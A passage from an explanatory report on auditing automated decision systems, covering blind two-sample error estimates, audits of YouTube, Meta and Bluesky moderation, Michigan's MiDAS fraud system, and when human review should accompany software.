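The studies are also short compared with a radiologist's career. The Stockholm radiologists had a median of 17 years' experience reading unfiltered scans. Radiologists who train in a programme where AI clears most of the normal scans will see far fewer of them, and nobody has yet tested whether they would be as good at dismissing false flags.

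The next large trial is more cautious because it keeps the first reader and tests whether AI can replace the second. It will enrol 700,000 women at 30 British sites (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

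## Measuring the errors of a running system, and what happened when human review was cut

The Stockholm and Córdoba trials could compare arrangements because radiologists also read the scans that the software had cleared. A platform that filters a billion posts, or an agency that filters benefit claims, has nobody reviewing everything its software clears, so it has to take samples to find out how often the system is wrong.

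### Two samples, judged blind

One random sample comes from the cases the system acted on, and the other from the cases it let through. The first shows how many of its actions were wrong, and the second shows how many bad cases it missed. Suppose the system removed R cases and passed P. If judges find that a share a of the removed sample is harmless and a share b of the passed sample is bad, then:

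false positives = a × R

misses = b × P

sensitivity = (1 − a) × R ÷ ((1 − a) × R + b × P)

false positive rate = a × R ÷ (a × R + (1 − b) × P)

In the earlier stream of 100,000 cases, the original filter working alone removes 5,850 cases and passes 94,150. Checking a few hundred of the removed cases is enough to show that about 85% of them are harmless. The misses are much harder to count because only 100 of the passed cases are bad, so a random sample of 1,000 passed cases will contain about one. It could easily contain none, which would suggest a sensitivity of 100%, or three, which would suggest 76%. With a sample of 10,000, the estimate would usually fall between 85% and 95%, around the true figure of 90%.

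*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) explains how YouTube uses its filter's scores to get more precise estimates from its samples. YouTube sorts views of videos into four groups by risk, plus a fifth for videos without a score, and samples the riskier groups more heavily. It then weights each group's result by the group's share of all views, so the heavier sampling doesn't distort the total. In Barnett's example, 0.2% of views are of videos that break the rules, and 4,000 views sampled this way give an estimate with a standard error of 0.054 percentage points. Simple random sampling would need about 6,800 views to match that. Google paid for Barnett's assessment, but the method is standard statistics. About half of the sample still comes from the lowest-risk group, because reviewers can only find the violations that the filter scored as low risk by checking views from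 that group.

The judges should not know which sample a case came from, how the filter scored it or what a reviewer decided, because any of these could sway them. Mixing the two samples hides most of this. It also makes bad cases less rare in the judges' queue, which should weaken the prevalence effect.

The judges' mistakes distort the estimate most in the passed sample. If they wrongly call 1% of harmless cases bad, the estimated number of misses in the stream rises from 100 to about 1,040. A second judge and a tie-breaker help reduce these mistakes. The standard also has to stay the same from one measurement to the next. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) recorded increases in nudity and graphic violence on Facebook and Instagram, and in bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed most of the increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected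 how they labelled the samples.

An organisation that wants to compare arrangements can apply each one to the same judged cases, as the paired screening trials did. Comparing one year's figures with the next year's gives weaker evidence, because the content, rules and thresholds may also have changed.

### One in ten or one in a thousand

In the same Meta report, the error rate depends heavily on whether mistakes are measured against all content or only against removals. People put hundreds of billions of posts and other items on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. Meta removed less than 1% of them, and less than 0.1% by mistake. Its precision, the share of removals that were correct, was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong.

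Both figures describe the same mistakes, but the first is more relevant to someone whose post has just been removed, and the second to someone about to post a holiday photograph. Neither shows the total number of mistakes. If people posted 300 billion items in three months and Meta removed 0.9% of them with 90% precision, it wrongly removed 270 million.

The smaller figure can also improve without any better decisions. If people posted enough extra holiday photographs to double the total number of items, and the filter removed none of them, the share wrongly removed would halve. Precision can mislead too, because a company can raise it by removing only the most obvious cases. Meta had announced in January 2025 that it would allow more speech, and it credited its smaller number of mistakes partly to using automated systems in a more targeted way. Some of the improvement may therefore have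 come with more misses. Meta checks for this using prevalence, its estimate of how common rule-breaking content remains, which it says stayed about the same in most areas. But it did not publish the share of rule-breaking content that it caught.

### The posts that Bluesky let through

Outsiders can work out that share for Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation decisions. Its default moderation service attaches labels such as "porn", "threat" or "rude" to posts, and the app hides the post or shows a warning, depending on the label and the user's settings. Software applies most of the labels for sexual and graphic images, while people apply the ones for rudeness, intolerance and threats. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, sampled 1,000 labelled posts from 2025 and 1,000 posts at random. Two researchers judged each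 post against Bluesky's policies, and a third settled disagreements.

The random sample came out like this:

| | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled by Bluesky | 6 | 0 |
| Not labelled | 21 | 973 |

The service missed 21 of the 27 unsafe posts in this sample, a sensitivity of 22%. With so few unsafe posts, the true figure could be anywhere from about 10% to 40%, but even at 40% the service would miss most of them. Precision was 100% and the false positive rate was zero, so anyone who checked only the labelled posts would have found no errors.

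Ten of the 27 posts were of kinds that the software handles, and it had caught six. The other 17 were of kinds that people label, and the moderators had caught none. Moderators can't read every post, so they mostly see what users report or the system shows them. Nobody seems to have sent them these 17, so the misses are little evidence about their judgement.

In the larger labelled sample, the judges agreed that 83.7% of posts were unsafe. This figure understates the precision of the service as a whole, because the sample took about equal numbers of posts from nine kinds of label. In actual use, about 71% of those labels were "porn", and the judges upheld all 111 "porn" labels they saw. Weighting each kind of label by how often Bluesky used it gives a precision of about 95%.

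The judges upheld 90% of the labels that software mostly applies and 76% of the ones that people apply. The people had the harder categories, and most of their labels were on replies, which the judges saw without the surrounding conversation, so the gap doesn't show that the people were less careful. Across all labels, the judges agreed with Bluesky on 91% of original posts and 72% of replies. Some of the apparent false positives may be the audit's mistakes, so auditors should get the same context that the reviewer had.

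Singh and colleagues also looked for misses where they expected to find them. They took 336 unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones and ran them through a copy of Bluesky's published rules, which flagged 47. Among the other 289, the judges found 36 unsafe posts. In 22 of these, the image software had detected the problem, but its score was below the threshold. In the other 14, it had given a high score to features that no rule used. A search like this finds misses quickly and helps to explain them, but it can't show how common they are. In a similar search in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), 35% of the posts were unsafe, compared with 2.7% in a random sample.

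Majumdar and colleagues then gave several AI models Bluesky's written policy and compared their verdicts with the service's on the same random posts.

| | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's moderation service | 100% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% |

The 12% doesn't match the 22% in the audit. All the sensitivities would be consistent with a slightly smaller set of 24 unsafe posts, three of which Bluesky had labelled.

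Gemini caught over five times as many unsafe posts as the existing mix of software and people, but nearly half of its flags were wrong. Although that is only about 13 wrong flags per thousand posts, it would come to about 15 million over the 1.14 billion posts that the researchers collected in ten months. If a person had to confirm each flag, reviewers would have to check about 110,000 posts a day. At 100 posts an hour each, that would take roughly 140 people on duty every day. Whether the combination would beat the existing service depends on how many correct flags those people would dismiss, which nobody has tested.

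### What appeals reveal and hide

Appeals can't replace sampling as a way to measure errors, because the appealed cases are not a random sample and nobody appeals when the filter misses something it should have caught. They do take less work than sampling, since the people affected find the mistakes themselves. A successful appeal is good evidence that one decision was wrong, and a rise in the share of appeals that succeed is a useful warning.

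YouTube's software normally flags videos and sends many of them to human reviewers, who clear millions of flagged videos each quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). In March 2020 YouTube sent many reviewers home because of the pandemic. It could either limit removals to what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would leave more harmful videos up, or let the software remove more videos without review, which would take down more harmless ones. It chose the second option and accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety.

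The figures for removals and appeals come from Tubefilter (2020), a news site about online video, and from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The last row, from Google's *Transparency Report*, is YouTube's estimate of misses, based on reviewers' judgments of a sample of views.

| | Oct–Dec 2019 | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
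| Videos removed | 5.9 million | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 109,000 | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 24,000 | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 22% | 25% | 50% |
| Share of views that were of rule-breaking videos | 0.16–0.18% | 0.17–0.20% | 0.18–0.21% |

The first column is the best baseline for the period before the cut, which began in March. But Google later revised that quarter's reinstatement figures, according to its *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, so the 22% is approximate.

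The doubled success rate of appeals shows that removals had become less accurate, but not how many were wrong. The 161,000 reinstated videos were 1.4% of all removals. If the removals that nobody appealed had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 5.6 million videos would have been removed by mistake. The true number is probably between 161,000 and 5.6 million, because people whose videos broke the rules have less reason to appeal, but that range is very wide.

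The millions of flags that reviewers normally cancel are better evidence of the software's errors. When most of that checking stopped, removals went up by 5.3 million. Some of the additional videos did break the rules, since YouTube had also widened what the software looked for, but a reviewer would probably have cleared many of them.

YouTube limited the damage by not issuing strikes, the penalties that count against a channel, for most videos removed without human review. This was sensible, but it may have made the appeal figures less informative, because someone who loses a video but receives no strike may not bother to appeal.

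The extra removals had no visible effect on misses. The share of views going to rule-breaking videos stayed about the same or rose slightly. It might have risen further if YouTube had chosen the other course, and videos that almost nobody watched hardly affect a measure based on views. Still, YouTube could have hoped that doubling its removals would make some difference.

By September YouTube was bringing reviewers back (Tubefilter, 2020), and its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, acknowledged that the machines had been less precise than people. Barnett's next figure is for January to March 2021, when YouTube removed 9.6 million videos. In the spring of 2022 it removed 4.4 million (Google, *YouTube Community Guidelines implementation update for Q2 2022*, 2022). In a more recent quarter in Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube removed 9.1 million videos and received 369,398 appeals, more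 than in spring 2020, but only 13% succeeded. A large number of removals therefore doesn't necessarily mean a large number of mistakes. Better software and the return of human review may both have contributed to the improvement, but the published totals don't show how much each contributed.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* describes the process. When an employer's wage records didn't match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants were presumed to have committed fraud if they didn't reply within 10 or 14 days, or if they picked certain multiple-choice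 answers, even if they said the mistake was unintentional. MiDAS then demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount. If the claimant didn't pay, it intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could take part of their wages.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed its fraud findings and published the final results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

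| | Computer decided alone | Computer referred the case to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Reversed | 85% | 44% |

News reports often give the first figure as 93%. That percentage comes from an early batch of 22,427 cases, of which the agency reversed 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

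Nobody assigned the cases in the table at random, so it doesn't establish that adding a person halved the errors. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) says that the second group involved contact with the claimant as well as with staff. Claimants who could explain themselves may have avoided a fraud finding, while those who never saw the questionnaire got one by default. The cases that went to an investigator may also have been more suspicious to begin with.

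The investigators were not an independent check either. The court found that staff could decide cases with the same "logic trees" as the software, including the rule that silence meant fraud. Staff also used the same wage calculation. The agency often had only an employer's total for a quarter, so it spread the wages evenly over the weeks. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March would then appear to have worked while claiming. In a partial count of the second group, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals to this averaging. Another 15% followed when the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. The staff had mostly repeated an error built into the rules, and the obvious remedy was to check with the claimant or the employer.

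Even the division between the groups is unclear. In one plaintiff's case, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the decision. But the file marked each stage as automatic, and the case had passed through them within seconds, late in the evening.

The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. MiDAS had often identified a real overpayment but wrongly classed it as fraud, and only fraud carried the penalty. Some reversals may also have cleared people who did commit fraud. After the US Department of Labor disallowed the averaging, the agency reversed the cases based on it unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and many employers didn't.

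The review covered only findings of fraud, so it can't show how many frauds MiDAS missed, with or without staff. Investigators who contacted claimants probably prevented some false positives, but a process in which 44% of findings didn't stand up was still very bad, and its human reviewers were following the computer's rules.

The Michigan figures are much stronger evidence about appeals. Nobody had appealed any of the 62,784 findings in the review, but about 44,000 of them, or 70%, were wrong. The agency had settled only 4,955 other cases on appeal. An official who assumed that claimants agreed because they hadn't appealed would usually have been wrong. Many claimants didn't appeal because they didn't know about the finding. MiDAS posted notices to online accounts that people no longer used, or mailed them to old addresses, and the 30-day deadline often passed before the claimant heard anything.

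### Meta's move to AI review

In March 2026, Meta announced that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its content enforcement and that it would rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). According to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026), which cites the Financial Times, language models had replaced people for about half of review requests by June, and the company was aiming for at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. Meta says that in its latest tests the AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

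Staff who spoke to the Guardian that November gave a quite different account, which Harrison Dupré (2026) summarises in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said the AI often misses nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removes posts that it shouldn't. Some teams have shrunk to half or two-thirds of their former size, and users find it harder than before to get a mistake corrected.

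Both accounts could be accurate. Meta's percentages are relative, so their importance depends on starting points it hasn't published. Suppose "mistakes" means wrongful removals, and that of every 1,000 posts people removed, 900 broke the rules and 100 didn't. The AI would then remove 990 posts that broke the rules and 87 that didn't, which raises precision from 90% to 92%. Both kinds of error would fall, but most users wouldn't notice.

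Accuracy can also fall for some posts while the average improves. Suppose that 80% of posts are in English and that people make mistakes equally often in every language. If the AI makes 30% fewer mistakes than people in English and 55% more in other languages, it makes 13% fewer overall. Meta's results suggest that the gains are uneven. It reported in March that AI caught twice as many violations as its review teams for adult sexual solicitation and cut mistakes by more than 60%. If the later tests included that category and found a similar improvement there, mistakes in the other categories must have fallen by less than 13% on average.

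The tests seem to measure the first decision, but much of what the staff complain about happens afterwards. A slightly worse appeals process can cancel the whole gain from fewer wrongful removals. Suppose Meta used to wrongly remove 100 posts and restore half of them, so 50 stayed down. If the AI wrongly removes only 87, but the smaller teams restore 40% of them, 52 stay down.

The staff accounts have weaknesses too. A few insiders can't measure an error rate, and people who handle complaints see the failures but not the millions of correct decisions. Employees whose colleagues have lost their jobs may also be biased against the replacement. But staff are well placed to notice that a team no longer exists or that corrections take longer, which an accuracy test wouldn't measure.

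According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each system with its most experienced reviewers before deployment and monitors it continuously afterwards. This procedure is reasonable, but for outsiders to check the result, Meta would have to publish the number of cases and the false positive and false negative rates for both people and AI, with the same figures for each language and type of violation.

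Wallace describes several wrongful restrictions that autumn, but they don't settle the matter either. On October 17, Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, in the middle of its national day of action. Meta first blamed an unusually high rate of posting, sharing or commenting, and a day later said its network security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. The suspension was an automated error, but it may have had nothing to do with the language models that replaced reviewers.

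### Conditions that favour the computer or the person

High volume is the usual argument for letting the computer decide, and it is a good one where the computer is nearly always right. Bluesky, for example, applied its "porn" label over seven million times in a year, and a person who checked every one would have found little to correct. The judges upheld only about half of the "rude" labels, even though people had applied them. Software that acted on rudeness by itself would need to be much more accurate than that and have access to the conversation.

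Speed also favors automation when the harm comes early. The median delay between a Bluesky post and its label was 5.5 seconds for "porn" and 8.4 days for "rude", by which time most of the people who were going to see the post had probably seen it. Where a mistake would also do serious harm, the computer can act at once and a person can check soon afterwards. After complaints during Brazil's presidential election, Meta told the electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the two campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Even two hours can be too long. The No Kings account was down for only about 90 minutes, but that was the busiest period of its day.

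How much of the harm can be undone matters more than how quickly the decision is formally reversed. YouTube could restore a video, but Michigan had taken people's wages and tax refunds. About 3,000 of them reached a $20 million settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the computer stopped deciding cases (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). YouTube's treatment of strikes suggests a compromise that would suit many organisations, in which the computer takes a step that is easy to reverse, such as hiding a video or pausing a payment, and the penalty waits until a person has reviewed the case.

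Either computers or human reviewers can have the advantage, depending on the language. Meta says that its new systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Where a company has no reviewers who speak a language, the alternative to the computer is no review, so even a mediocre filter may be an improvement. But a system can process a language and still judge its content poorly, and the staff accounts suggest that Meta's systems have this weakness. The audit should therefore include enough cases from each language to calculate a separate error rate for it.

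It is less clear whether people or software cope better with opponents who keep changing their behaviour. Meta lists scams and drug sales among the work best suited to AI because the tactics change so often. Software can apply a new lesson to every case at once, but somebody has to discover the new tactic first, and fixed rules like Bluesky's will miss it until then. YouTube says its reviewers' decisions also train its software, so a company that cuts its reviewers loses some of the information that keeps the filter up to date. It can replace some of that information by having people judge a fresh random sample every day. Barnett advises YouTube to look at averages over 30 days as well as 90, since a long average reacts slowly when violations change quickly.

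Full automation also depends on appeals more than the other arrangements do, because no one else will catch a false positive. An appeal can work only if the person hears about the decision in time and whoever considers the appeal is free to question the rule behind it. An organisation can test whether appeals work by having a random sample of unappealed decisions judged blind. In Michigan, about 70 fraud findings in such a sample of 100 would have been wrong.
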